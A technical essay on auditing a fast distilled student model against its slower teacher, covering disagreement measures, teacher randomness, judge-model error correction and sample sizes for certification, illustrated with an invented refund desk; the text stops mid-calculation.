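# Auditing a distilled fast policy against its slower teacher

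## What is being audited, and why agreement can be lost

Distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, to reproduce the behaviour of another, the teacher. The teacher is usually large, slow and expensive to run, and the student is usually much smaller. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) defines distillation as a strong model producing the training signal and a smaller one learning to reproduce it, and credits the framework to a 2015 paper by Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean.

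In the cases covered here, the student reproduces a policy, which in machine learning means any rule that takes a situation and returns a decision. A thermostat has a very simple policy, such as turning the heating on below 19 degrees. A program that reads a customer's complaint and decides whether to pay a refund also has a policy, but one too complex to write out in a line. Distillation can work because two models with completely different internals can still have nearly the same policy.

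To distil a policy, the operator collects a large number of inputs, runs the teacher on each, records the decisions, and adjusts the student until its decisions match. A common measure of the mismatch is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(t_i \mid x_i)$$

where $x_i$ is the $i$-th training input, $t_i$ is the teacher's decision on it, and $p(t_i \mid x_i)$ is the probability that the student gives to that decision. Training pushes $L$ down. Note that $L$ is an average, and an average over inputs that somebody happened to collect. It puts no direct constraint on the student's decisions for inputs unlike those $N$, and it can be low even if the student gets some small group of inputs wrong nearly every time.

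Here, an audit means running the teacher on an input the student has already decided and comparing the two decisions. It measures the student's faithfulness to the teacher rather than its correctness, because a faithful student also copies the teacher's mistakes. In *CHSM8* (2026), a small model that labels chess games had an error rate of 4.5%, almost the same as its teacher's 4.7%.

### Why operators replace the teacher

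Operators distill a slow teacher into a faster student to reduce cost and latency, the time between an input's arrival and the decision. *Iterate on an LLM, Serve on an SLM* (Wang, 2026) gives figures for a system that helps home-care agencies fill shifts by deciding yes or no for each caregiver, up to 1,000 times per shift. The teacher, GPT-5.4-nano, takes 7.1 seconds for a typical decision and costs between $1.90 and $7.70 per thousand decisions. The student, an eight-billion-parameter model, takes 2.9 seconds and costs an estimated $0.19 to $0.38 per thousand if the operator keeps the hardware fully busy.

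Reviewing everything with a slow reasoning model takes a significant share of computing power, even at a company with a great deal of hardware. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* reports that safety reasoning used as much as 16% of computing power in some launches. For sensitive domains such as biology, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to pick out the relevant content, and the slow reasoning model reviews only that. Distillation goes further, since the fast model makes the decision itself.

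### Three pairs

The oldest kind of pair comes from control engineering. Model predictive control is a method for steering a machine or a chemical process by looking ahead. At every control interval the controller solves an optimisation problem, roughly

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \sum_{i=0}^{N-1} l(x_i,u_i) + l_f(x_N), \qquad x_{i+1}=f(x_i,u_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is the state of the system at step $i$, $u_i$ the control input, $f$ a model of how the system responds, $l$ the cost of each step and $l_f$ the cost of the final state. The states and inputs must also stay within set limits. The controller applies only the first input, $u_0$, and then solves the whole problem again, which can be far too slow for real-time control of a fast-moving system. *Neural Networks for Fast Optimisation in Model Predictive Control* (Gonzalez Arango, Asadi and colleagues, 2023) reviews attempts to train a neural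 network on the solver's solutions, so that one pass through the network replaces the optimisation. This can be several orders of magnitude faster, but the exact controller's guarantees, such as stability and staying within the limits, no longer hold unless the designer takes special steps to preserve them.

The teacher and student that a business is most likely to meet are a large language model and a small classifier trained on its labels. *LANTERN* (Fu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier that serves live traffic at LinkedIn. It reads a member's profile and a job description and rates the fit as low, medium or high. The engineers had a large proprietary model produce fit levels and explanations, kept the answers that human annotators judged good, and used them to train an in-house teacher with seven billion parameters. That teacher then labelled a far larger set of examples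 for the classifier, which has 0.4 billion parameters and answers 95% of requests within 0.3 seconds. *Knowledge Distillation for Enhancing Walmart E-commerce Search Relevance Using Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar approach to product search, also with a seven-billion-parameter teacher.

Some students answer immediately where their teacher reasons at length. LinkedIn also has one of these, which its developers, Le, Lu and colleagues (2026), describe in *SAGE*. The teacher is OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model that scores search results from 0 to 4 under a written grading policy. The engineers trained an eight-billion-parameter student on 312,000 of o3's graded examples, and it costs 92 times less to run. It was still too slow for live search, so they distilled again, into a model pruned from 0.6 billion parameters. They included written reasons in the small model's training,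 but in live search it skips the reasoning and outputs a single token, the smallest unit of text a language model produces.

Le and colleagues use Cohen's kappa to measure how much agreement survives such a chain. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. In one of their two search products, the eight-billion-parameter student scores 0.81 against o3. The live model's score of 0.767 measures its agreement with that student, not with o3. Anyone auditing the live model would therefore have to decide which of the two larger models to treat as the teacher.

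### Where AI alignment took up the idea

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend. The idea of checking a fast copy against a slow overseer entered the field with Paul Christiano's iterated distillation and amplification, a scheme for training systems that outperform people but still pursue what people want.

The process starts with a person and a fast agent that has learned to imitate that person. In the amplification step, the person gets many copies of the agent as assistants, splits a hard task into parts, hands them out and assembles the answers. This combination is slower than the agent alone but, if things go well, makes better decisions than either the person or the agent. In the distillation step, a new fast agent learns to reproduce the combination's decisions. The person then gets copies of the new agent, and the cycle repeats.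 Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero used a similar loop, in which a slow search through possible moves improved on a neural network's suggestions and the network then learned to predict what the search would choose.

OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), by Christiano and Dario Amodei, reports early trials on five toy problems, such as finding the shortest path between two points on a graph, with an algorithm in place of the person. The method did about as well as ordinary training on the right answers. This is encouraging, but the problems were much simpler than handling refund requests.

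One amplified decision takes many calls to the fast agent, so running the slow process on every call would take too much computation. Christiano proposes using the amplified process to evaluate a random subset of the calls. Because the subset is random, the errors found in it can be used to estimate the total. If the slow process evaluates a fraction $x$ of all calls, it finds on average $x$ times the total number of errors, so the total is about $1/x$ times the number found. If it checks 1% of calls, the total is about a hundred times the number found.

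The same arithmetic applies to an audit after release, but Christiano's scheme uses the checks for training, so each one yields a correction that changes the agent. The resulting guarantee covers average performance over the sequence of training tasks. Christiano acknowledges that an agent deployed after a period of training could perform arbitrarily badly until someone supplies corrective data, and that for a catastrophic failure the correction comes too late.

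An audit after release starts from that gap. It holds the student fixed to determine whether this version may keep making decisions alone. It also holds the teacher fixed, whereas in iterated amplification the overseer contains copies of the latest agent and so changes every round. The operator can retrain the student on the disagreements the audit finds, but this produces a new student, and the old measurements do not transfer to it.

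### An invented refund desk

In this invented example, a shop receives 200,000 refund requests a day. The student model approves each request, refuses it, or refers it to a person. The teacher re-checks 1% of the requests, or 2,000 a day, and could take over at most 40,000 a day. At release, the two models disagreed on 2% of requests. The student's certificate, which records its permission to act alone, allows disagreement on up to 3%.

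At a 2% disagreement rate, student and teacher would disagree on 4,000 requests a day, but the shop sees only the disagreements among the 2,000 requests that the teacher re-checks. Those 2,000 are a sample, a randomly chosen part of the traffic from which the shop estimates the disagreement rate for all of it. The sample contains 40 disagreements on average, but the count varies by chance from day to day. If the true rate stays at 2%, the count will be between 28 and 52 on about 95% of days.

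For this reason, a careful estimate includes a range. A day with 40 disagreements gives an estimate of 2%, with a range from about 1.4% to 2.6% at a 95% confidence level. Ranges calculated this way contain the true rate about 95 times in 100, which describes the method rather than any particular day's range. A higher confidence level requires a wider range or a bigger sample.

A false alarm is an alarm on a day when nothing has changed. If the shop raises an alarm whenever the count exceeds 50, it will have a false alarm about one day in twenty, or about 18 a year. Raising the threshold to 60 nearly eliminates false alarms, but then the shop will miss a student whose disagreement rate has risen to 3% on about half of all days. With 2,000 checks a day and only one day's count, no threshold eliminates both false alarms and missed changes.

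### How agreement is lost

New inputs are the most obvious possible cause of lost agreement. As products, seasons and customers' wording change, the student receives requests unlike any in its training set. Le and colleagues repeatedly found unusual queries in live traffic that their written grading policy did not cover, and they draw fresh samples every day partly to catch such shifts.

Disagreement can also rise when only the mix of familiar inputs changes. Suppose 95% of refund requests concern ordinary purchases, where the models disagree 1.5% of the time, and 5% concern cancelled events, where they disagree 11.5% of the time. The overall rate is then the 2% measured at release. If storms cancel a summer of concerts and event requests grow to 20% of the traffic, the overall rate rises to 3.5%, which is past the limit, even though neither model has changed.

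Sometimes engineers change the student by retraining it, shrinking it, or altering the text it receives. While preparing their classifier for live use, Fu and colleagues cut job descriptions by about 80% and then replaced a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a 0.4-billion-parameter one. Each graphics processor could then serve four times as many requests, and offline tests showed negligible loss. They kept the larger model as a fallback for other languages. That seems like sensible engineering, but an auditor has to treat the smaller model as a new student, however good its offline averages are.

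A change in the teacher has the same effect on the disagreement rate, and is easier to overlook because the live system stays the same. Wang describes how an early version of the shift-filling agent approved only 2 of 49 caregivers. After the developers altered one line of its instructions, it approved 40 of the same 49. A student that had perfectly copied the earlier version would disagree with the later one on at least 38 of the 49, although neither model's parameters had changed. Le and colleagues had a similar problem with measurement at LinkedIn. Whenever the grading policy changed, quality scores could shift even though the search system had not changed, and the shift looked like a fault. They addressed this by giving the policy version numbers, as programmers do with software.

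The hardest case is a student whose earlier decisions affect the states it must act on later. In the control problem above, the next state $x_{i+1}$ depends on the present input $u_i$. A student that chooses a slightly wrong input therefore reaches a slightly different state, chooses again from there, and may drift into states that the teacher would never have reached and that the training data hardly cover.

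This problem is acute for driverless cars. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains that its teacher models are too big to run on a vehicle, so the company distils them into students that drive. A separate onboard layer checks each planned path. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls testing such a student on recordings of past drives insufficient, because the recorded traffic does not respond to what the car does. Waymo relies instead on closed-loop simulation, in which the other vehicles react.

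The student's decisions may affect later requests even in refunds, which look safer because each request seems to stand alone. If the student is slightly readier than the teacher to approve claims that a parcel never arrived, some customers will notice, and more of those claims will come in. A replay of last month's requests would miss this change in traffic. Wang, whose results all come from offline replay, says that the true test is a trial on live traffic.

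### The operator's five tasks

The shop first has to define disagreement and decide whether "refuse" against "refer" is as serious as "approve" against "refuse". Only then can it certify the student, by measuring the disagreement rate before release and recording which version may act alone, on which kinds of request, and within what limit. Once the student is live, the shop must sample its decisions, choosing which ones to check with the 2,000 teacher runs available each day. From the results it has to detect drift, a lasting change in the disagreement rate, amid random variation. If the true rate has passed 3%, the shop must revoke the certificate and let something else decide. The teacher can take 40,000 requests a day, one in five, so the shop needs to settle beforehand what happens to the other 160,000.

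## Deciding what counts as disagreement

The refund shop's 2% disagreement rate and 3% limit (invented, like all the shop's figures) mean little until the shop defines when two decisions count as different. If the teacher refuses a request and the student refers it to a person, that person may also refuse it a day later. If both models approve a request, one may have been nearly certain and the other close to refusing. The same 2,000 audits can give quite different rates depending on whether the shop counts such cases as disagreements.

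### Comparing decisions on one request

Top-choice agreement is the share of inputs on which both models give the same decision:

$$A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\{t_i = s_i\}$$

The teacher's and the student's decisions on the $i$-th audited input are $t_i$ and $s_i$. If a model outputs probabilities, its decision is the most probable option. The agreement rate $A$ is the average over the audited inputs of $\mathbf{1}\{t_i = s_i\}$, which is 1 if the decisions match and 0 if they differ. The disagreement rate is $1-A$. This is the easiest measure to collect, but it treats all mismatches alike and ignores how confident the models were.

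*Faithful Knowledge Distillation* (Lamb, Brunel and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the confidence problem and a related one with a handwritten 3 that a teacher and its student both classify correctly. After a tiny change to the image, the teacher still outputs 3 but the student outputs 8. After a different tiny change, both still output 3, but with very different confidence. Measuring top-choice agreement on the original image would not reveal either problem. For refunds, the equivalent of a tiny change might be a customer's choice of one word over another.

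Two common measures use the full probabilities. Let $p(a)$ and $q(a)$ be the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to decision $a$ on one request. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from teacher to student is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

and the total variation distance is

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q)=\frac{1}{2}\sum_a |p(a)-q(a)|$$

KL divergence and total variation are both zero when the student and teacher assign identical probabilities, and an auditor would average either one over many requests. KL divergence has no upper limit, so a single request can dominate the average if the student gives almost no probability to a decision that the teacher considers likely. Total variation stays between 0 and 1. If both models drew their decisions at random from their probabilities, the probability that they would differ on a request would be at least the total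 variation.

Two invented requests show how far these measures can diverge from top-choice agreement. The probabilities are in the order approve, refuse, refer.

| Request | Teacher | Student | Same top choice? | KL | TV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged lamp | 0.90, 0.08, 0.02 | 0.55, 0.40, 0.05 | Yes | 0.296 | 0.35 |
| Late return | 0.51, 0.47, 0.02 | 0.47, 0.51, 0.02 | No | 0.003 | 0.04 |

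Top-choice agreement counts only the late return as a disagreement, although both models give it nearly even odds. KL divergence and total variation are far larger for the lamp, even though both models choose to refund the customer. The shop acts on decisions, so I would count the late return as the disagreement. The lamp is more of a warning, because the student could easily refuse a similar return.

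The probability-based measures also need the teacher's overall probability of approving a request, which a single run may not provide. A reasoning model writes out an argument before it decides, and its final probabilities depend on that argument. To estimate how often the model would approve across all the arguments it might have written, an auditor has to run it many times on the same request.

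### Agreement by chance, agreement by competence

High agreement can be cheap. Suppose two models each approve 95% of requests and refuse the rest, and that their decisions have nothing to do with each other. They both approve $0.95 \times 0.95 = 90.25\%$ of the time and both refuse $0.05 \times 0.05 = 0.25\%$ of the time, so they agree on 90.5% of requests by chance. Cohen's kappa, which the LinkedIn engineers used, corrects for this:

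$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. If the two models in fact agree on 96% of requests, then $\kappa = (0.96 - 0.905)/(1 - 0.905) \approx 0.58$. They have covered a little over half the distance from chance to perfect agreement. A student that approved everything would agree with this teacher 95% of the time and have a kappa of exactly 0.

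Kappa works well for catching that sort of student before release, but it is a poor limit to write into a certificate because it depends on the mix of decisions. With 2% disagreement, kappa is 0.79 if both models approve 95% of requests and refuse the rest, and 0.94 if both approve 80%, refuse 12% and refer 8%. A seasonal change in traffic could therefore move kappa even if the models disagreed just as often as before. For the same reason, converting LinkedIn's kappas into disagreement rates requires knowing how often each grade occurred.

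Two models also agree because both are good at the task, and kappa doesn't separate that from successful copying. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with three independently trained models whose accuracies are 55%, 75% and 95%. The weakest and the strongest can agree on at most 60% of inputs, while the middle one and the strongest must agree on at least 70%. The middle model agrees with the strongest more often because it is right more often, though it is no more a copy of the strongest than the weakest is.

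As a control, they train a second student by the same procedure from a different, independent teacher, and measure how often each student agrees with the first teacher. If the second student agrees almost as often as the first, the agreement comes mostly from general competence.

Stanton and colleagues ran this comparison on image classifiers that sort small images into 100 categories. Their best student agreed with its teacher, five networks with pooled predictions, on only 86% of test images. Students of unrelated teachers often agreed with that teacher nearly as much. Even when student and teacher had the same architecture, so that a perfect copy was possible, agreement on test images stayed below 80%. On an easier task, recognising handwritten digits with a small network, agreement exceeded 99%.

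Lack of training data was not the main reason the student disagreed with its teacher. In a simpler version of the experiment, the student disagreed on about a fifth of the images it had trained on, and training it more than sixteen times as long raised agreement only from 79% to 83%. Agreement rose to nearly 100% when the student's parameters started close enough to the teacher's, so a faithful copy existed but ordinary training didn't find it. These are older image models choosing among 100 options, so their percentages are weak evidence about a modern student choosing among three. I think the control is the more lasting contribution. If an unrelated refund classifier also agreed with the shop's teacher on 97.5% of requests, the student's 98% would mostly show that refund requests are easy to classify.

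### Does a more accurate student agree more?

Many operators already track accuracy, so using it as a proxy for agreement would be convenient. Two studies from 2025 reach different conclusions about whether accuracy and agreement go together.

Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, trained pairs of identical students, one on the teacher's outputs and one on the correct labels, and varied how much data each pair received. On the 100-category image task, distillation raised accuracy from 35% to about 61% when students had a tenth of the teacher's data, but added only 2 points when they had all of it. The accuracy a student gained from distillation had a strong positive correlation with the agreement it gained with its teacher, which partly revises the earlier picture, although agreement never reached 100%.

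Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, studied language models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on reasoning and instruction-following tasks. Distillation improved the smaller students' average scores by up to 10%. On all six mathematics tests, however, students that scored higher tended to agree less with the teacher. The rank correlations ranged from −0.09 to −0.63, and only two were statistically significant. On common-sense questions the correlations were weak, with some positive and some negative.

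These results may be compatible. A student with little data learns mostly from the teacher, so it improves by agreeing with the teacher more. Ramesh and colleagues compared students of different sizes and found that the larger ones agreed less with the teacher after distillation. A larger student already solves many problems in its own way, and it will be right in some of its disagreements with the teacher. The shop therefore can't infer from a rising accuracy score whether its disagreement rate has gone up or down, and has to compare the student's decisions with the teacher's.

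### When the teacher's own answers vary

So far we have assumed that the teacher makes one fixed decision per request. But many language models draw each token at random according to its probability, so the same request can lead to "approve" on one run and "refuse" on the next. An audit then compares the student with one random draw from the teacher.

Suppose the teacher gives decision $a$ on request $x$ with probability $p(a \mid x)$. Two teacher runs on that request match with probability $\sum_a p(a \mid x)^2$, which is the teacher's self-agreement. A student that always gives decision $s$ matches a teacher run with probability $p(s \mid x)$. If the teacher approves a request 75% of the time and refuses it 25% of the time, its self-agreement is $0.75^2 + 0.25^2 = 62.5\%$. A student that always approves matches the teacher 75% of the time, which is more often than the teacher matches itself.

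Suppose 6% of the shop's requests are borderline in exactly this way and the teacher always gives the same decision on the other 94%. Two runs of the teacher would disagree on 2.25% of all requests, and the best possible student would disagree with a single run on 1.5%. Three quarters of the 2% disagreement measured at release would then come from the teacher's randomness, and retraining the student could not remove it.

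Niu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Staged Semantic Distillation*, measured the effect in a market simulator. Its 200 trading agents read news and prices, write an analysis for the day, then choose to buy or sell in each of five rounds. A commercial language model, deepseek-chat, generates the agents' analyses and decisions, and simulating 102 days takes 203,100 calls to it. Niu and colleagues trained the student, a 13-million-parameter network that writes no text, on the record of a single run, which contains only one sample of the teacher's decision for each situation.

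To find out how much of that record was luck, they took 1,998 first-round situations from the test days and ran the teacher 20 more times on each, under two conditions. In one, they kept the recorded analysis and asked only for a new decision, and in the other, the teacher wrote a new analysis before deciding. They scored agreement with the recorded decisions as balanced accuracy, which averages the agreement rates on recorded buys and recorded sells, so a model that always buys scores 0.5.

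The teacher's self-agreement was 0.937 with the recorded analysis and 0.786 with a fresh one, so more than a fifth of its decisions changed when it wrote the analysis again. The student scored 0.910 when it received the teacher's analysis and 0.725 when it wrote its own. Dividing the student's scores by the teacher's self-agreement gives 97.1% (95% interval 95.8% to 98.4%) with the teacher's analysis and 92.3% (89.0% to 95.4%) with the student's own.

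Niu and colleagues warn against reading those ratios as marks out of 100. A constant predictor, which gives the same answer every time, reaches 53.4% in the first condition ($0.5/0.937$) and 63.6% in the second ($0.5/0.786$), so a useless student looks better when the teacher is more random. If we count from the 0.5 floor instead of from zero, the student recovers about 94% of the teacher's margin with the recorded analysis and about 79% with its own, compared with the 92.3% ratio.

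The ratio can also exceed 100%, since a student that always picks the teacher's most common decision will match the record more often than a fresh draw from the teacher does. Niu and colleagues estimate that such a student would score 0.948 and 0.830. The real student reaches 96.0% and 87.4% of those scores. The study covers one simulator and one recorded run, and the teacher's provider doesn't let users fix the version. Repeating the test on 128 of the situations four days later changed the teacher's self-agreement by less than half a point.

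If the shop re-runs a random teacher only when it disagrees with the student, and drops the disagreement if the second run matches the student, the measured disagreement rate can only fall, because the shop never re-runs the teacher on chance agreements. In the invented example with 6% borderline requests, the best student's disagreement would fall from 1.5% to under 0.4% without any change in either model. Second runs are useful if the shop makes them on a random sample of audited requests and reports the teacher's self-agreement separately.

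### One token can carry the decision

Language model developers often measure closeness token by token. If two 200-token refund messages differ only in "approved" versus "declined", they agree on 99.5% of tokens but give opposite decisions.

Shen, Chen and Mao (2026), in *When Top-K Misses the Decision*, traced a failure of this kind from training to behaviour. They distilled two teachers into one student, all nine-billion-parameter language models. One teacher specialised in tool calls, which are requests for an outside program to do something, and the other in plain answers. To save computing and data transfer, the teachers passed on only their 32 most probable tokens at each position. On 500 prompts that called for a plain answer, those tokens held 99.99% of the teacher's probability. This made the shortcut look safe, but the figure measures how much of the teacher's signal survived, not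 how close the student came to the teacher.

The special token that opens a tool call was on the teacher's list for only 0.4% of the prompts, because the plain-answer teacher gave it almost no probability. Training rescaled both models' probabilities to add up to 1 over the listed tokens. Suppose the student gives this token a probability of 14%, the teacher gives it essentially zero, and their remaining probabilities are in the same proportions. The KL divergence is $-\log 0.86 \approx 0.15$ over the full vocabulary but zero over the teacher's list, which omits the token, so training does not correct the difference.

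The finished student called a tool on 14.2% of the examples where it should have answered directly. When Shen and colleagues restored the missing token at the first position of the answer, the share of these examples with a call at the first token fell from 13.4% to 3.1%, but the share with a later call rose from 0.8% to 10.4%. The total was still 13.5%, so an auditor who checked only the first token would have wrongly reported that the repair had largely worked. Restoring the token at every position lowered the total to 3.7%, while adding an unrelated token of similar probability left it at about 13%. After the full repair, however, the student made only 79.1% of the calls it should have made, down from 91.5%.

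An audit should compare decisions in the complete output. Shen and colleagues did this with a parser, a program that searches the text for a tool call wherever it occurs.

### Single steps and whole episodes

A student may handle a refund request with one decision, or it may make several by chatting with the customer, asking for a photograph and then deciding whether to give the refund. A step-level comparison gives the teacher the conversation so far and records what it would do next, while an episode-level comparison uses the outcome of the whole conversation.

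If student and teacher disagree on 2% of steps, independently for each step, then about 18% of ten-step episodes contain at least one disagreement ($1 - 0.98^{10}$). Only some of these disagreements will change the episode's outcome, so the step rate alone doesn't determine how often outcomes differ.

Niu and colleagues made both kinds of comparison in their simulator. When the student received the teacher's recorded analysis and history at every round, its balanced accuracy over the test period was 0.835. When it had to build on its own earlier outputs within each day, as it would in use, the score fell to 0.778. The drop was larger for a version of the student that had never practised on its own outputs, which scored 0.814 with the teacher's history and 0.719 with its own. A step-level audit would have found only a 2-point gap between the two versions, instead of the 6-point gap that appeared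 when they built on their own outputs.

In a full simulation, the student mostly picked the same side of the market as the teacher but traded far less, at 2,322 lots per index per day against the teacher's 13,484. The agreement score for buying and selling could not show this difference because it left out the size of the orders.

During an episode, the student's earlier steps can create unfamiliar situations in which the teacher's judgement may be worse too. *ADWIN* (Liang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tracked a teacher's predictions along 2,048 texts that a student had written. Further into a text, the teacher spread its probability more widely over possible next tokens, and the student's token fell outside the teacher's preferred ones more often.

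Some of this uncertainty may be the correct response to a muddled text rather than an error. But Liang and colleagues also trained students on the teacher's feedback for short openings only. These students averaged 60.9 on six mathematics and coding tests, against 59.3 for students that received feedback on their full texts, and their training used less than a third of the computation. This suggests that the teacher's late feedback is less valuable than its early feedback. An auditor should therefore measure the teacher's self-agreement separately for late steps, and treat a disagreement at those steps as weaker evidence against the student than one at the first step.

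### Comparing free text

Some students write replies or explanations, and two good replies rarely match word for word. Ramesh and colleagues left instruction-following tasks out of their agreement measure for this reason. Textual similarity scores can be high even when the decisions differ. In the market simulator, the student's version of the daily analysis had an average cosine similarity of 0.943 to the teacher's, where 1 means the two texts' embeddings point in the same direction. Yet the student's balanced accuracy was 18 points lower with its own analysis than with the teacher's.

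The safest approach is to extract the decision and compare only that. If the model must enter approve, refuse or refer in a fixed field, a short program can read it. The program will sometimes fail on unstructured text, so the auditor has to decide in advance how to count the failures. Dropping them would hide it if the student tends to produce garbled output.

When the content of a reply matters too, the auditor can write a rubric, a fixed list of questions to answer about each reply separately. For a refund message, the questions might be whether it promises money, how much, by what date, and whether it asks the customer to return the goods. The auditor states beforehand which answers must match, so that a difference in the amount counts as disagreement but a difference in politeness doesn't.

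A person can fill in the rubric for a few dozen replies a day. For 2,000, the shop would probably use a judging model, a language model that reads both replies and reports whether they differ. The judge's mistakes then enter the disagreement rate. Let $d$ be the true rate, $h$ the share of real disagreements that the judge catches, and $f$ the share of real agreements that it wrongly flags. The rate the shop observes is

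$$r = hd + f(1-d)$$

If the judge catches 90% of disagreements and wrongly flags 3% of agreements, a true rate of 2% appears as 4.7%, well past the shop's limit, and about three in five flags are false. Provided the shop knows $h$ and $f$, it can solve for the true rate:

$$d = \frac{r-f}{h-f}$$

When disagreement is rare, this correction is sensitive to small errors in the judge's false-flag rate. If that rate rises from 3% to 4% and the shop still uses the old value, the corrected estimate rises from 2% to 3.1%, even though the student and teacher haven't changed. People therefore need to check a random sample of the judge's verdicts, including those that found no difference, and repeat the check whenever the judge or its instructions change. Uncertainty about $h$ and $f$ also widens the range around the final estimate. It's much easier to do without a judge if the output contains a decision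 field.

### A comparison rule for the refund desk

The refund desk has such a field, and approval always means the full price, so the shop only needs to compare three possible decisions. It still has to decide how much each mismatch matters. A cost-weighted rate gives every combination of decisions a weight:

$$C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(t_i, s_i)$$

with $w = 0$ when the decisions match. The weights can change which student looks best. Shen and colleagues compared the student that made 14.2% unnecessary calls and missed 8.5% of the necessary ones with another version that made 7.4% and missed 13.0%. They measured these errors against correct answers and not against a teacher, but the arithmetic is the same. If a missed call costs twice as much as an unnecessary one, the first student has the lower average cost. If the two errors cost the same, the second does.

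The shop and its weights are invented for this example. A needless referral, which takes a few minutes of an employee's time, counts as one unit. A wrong approval counts as ten, because the shop seldom gets the money back, and a wrong refusal counts as five, because the customer can appeal. "Wrong" here means only that the teacher decided otherwise, so the total leaves out errors that both models share.

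| Teacher's decision | Student approves | Student refuses | Student refers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Refuse | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Refer | 6 | 3 | 0 |

Consider two days with 40 disagreements each among 2,000 audits, or 2%. On Monday there are 34 needless referrals, 4 wrong refusals and 2 wrong approvals, for a cost of 74, or 3.7 per hundred requests. On Tuesday there are 10 needless referrals, 4 wrong refusals and 26 wrong approvals, for a cost of 290, or 14.5 per hundred. The plain rate is the same on both days, so the shop needs both numbers. Its written rule reads:

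1. The teacher receives the request, order record and refund policy exactly as they stood when the student decided.
2. We compare the decision field only. Differences in the wording of the reply don't count.
3. If the student's field is unreadable, the request goes to a person, so we record "refer". If the teacher's field is unreadable, we run the teacher once more, and if that fails too, we count a disagreement with weight 1.
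4. Any difference between the two decisions counts as one disagreement. The certificate's 3% limit applies to this plain rate.
5. Each disagreement also adds its weight from the table, so a wrong approval adds 10 and a needless referral adds 1. We report the total per hundred audited requests beside the plain rate.
6. The teacher's first readable decision is final. Each day we run the teacher again on 100 audited requests chosen at random, and use those runs only to report its self-agreement.
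7. If we change the teacher, its settings, the weights or this rule, we start a new series of measurements and don't compare it with the old one.

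## Certifying the student before release

Once the refund shop has a comparison rule, it can test the student and issue a certificate. Someone who reads the certificate a year later should be able to repeat the test, so it has to list everything that could change the result. The shop and the certificate below are both invented.

| Entry | Refund desk |
|---|---|
| Student | Version 4.2, with its instructions, input format, numerical precision and time limit |
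| Teacher | Version 7, with its instructions, refund policy and sampling settings; self-agreement 97.8% |
| Scope | All refund requests, about 200,000 a day; the student may approve, refuse or refer |
| Comparison rule | The shop's seven-point rule, version 1 |
| Ceilings | 3% for all disagreements, 0.01% for grave errors |
| Confidence level | 95% for each ceiling |
| Sample | 56,000 live requests chosen at random, 2,000 a day, 1 to 28 September 2026 |
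| Result | 1,120 disagreements (2.0%, upper bound 2.1%); no grave errors (upper bound 0.0053%) |
| Date | 1 October 2026, with the conditions that end the permission |

A grave error here is the student approving a refund of more than $5,000 that the teacher refuses. The rate of grave errors needs its own ceiling because a few of them would barely change the overall error rate.

The settings matter because a student's behaviour can change without retraining. Karg, Alamo and Lucia (2019), in *Probabilistic performance validation of deep learning-based robust NMPC controllers*, trained neural networks to steer a simulated towing kite that must stay at least 100 metres up. One network broke the height limit in 1 of 1,388 simulated flights. When they added a 65-millisecond delay to imitate the cheap chip it would run on, the same network broke the limit in 14. That is about 1% of flights, below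 the 2% they had set out to allow, but the network still failed their test, which permitted at most three failures. A certificate issued for the network without the delay should therefore not be relied on once the delay is added.

### How many comparisons the test needs

Suppose the student's true disagreement rate is 2%, and the shop wants to be confident that it is below 3%. At 95% confidence, the test must give a student whose true rate is exactly 3% at most a 5% chance of passing. A student that passes is not necessarily 95% likely to be below 3%, because that probability also depends on the share of submitted students whose true rates are 3% or more.

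The simplest calculation uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of independent values between 0 and 1 is likely to stray from its expected value. A comparison gives such a value if we count a disagreement as 1 and a match as 0. With a true rate $d$ and a measured rate $\hat d$ over $n$ comparisons,

$$P(d-\hat d \ge \varepsilon)\le e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

If the shop measures 2%, the gap to the ceiling is $\varepsilon = 0.01$. Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives

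$$n=\frac{\ln 20}{2\times 0.01^2}\approx 14{,}979$$

So the shop needs about 15,000 comparisons. Even then, a student whose true rate is 2% will fail about half the time, because its measured rate will be above 2%. To give that student a 90% chance of passing, the shop needs about 19,700 comparisons.

It can do much better by calculating the chance of each possible count. If the comparisons are independent, the number of disagreements follows the binomial distribution, and the shop needs a pass mark $c$ such that a student at 3% rarely scores $c$ or lower:

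$$\sum_{k=0}^{c}\binom{n}{k}\,0.03^k\,0.97^{\,n-k}\le 0.05$$

With 2,105 comparisons, a student passes if it disagrees with the teacher at most 50 times. A student with a true disagreement rate of 3% averages 63 disagreements and has a 4.9% chance of passing. A student with a rate of 2% averages 42 and passes about 90% of the time. At 2,000 checks a day, the comparisons take the teacher roughly a day. Hoeffding's inequality would require about nine times as many for the same chance of passing. If the measured rate is exactly 2%, 17 disagreements in 850 comparisons would be enough to pass, and the difference from Hoeffding's inequality is even larger.

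Hoeffding's inequality requires so many samples because it has to hold for any values between 0 and 1, including a fair coin, which has the largest possible variance, 0.25. A disagreement that occurs 3% of the time has a variance of only $0.03\times0.97\approx0.029$.

Grave errors need a different plan, because the shop hopes to see none at all. If the true rate is $q$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ comparisons is $(1-q)^n$. For a ceiling of 0.01%, the shop needs

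$$0.9999^n\le 0.05,\qquad n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.9999}\approx 29{,}956$$

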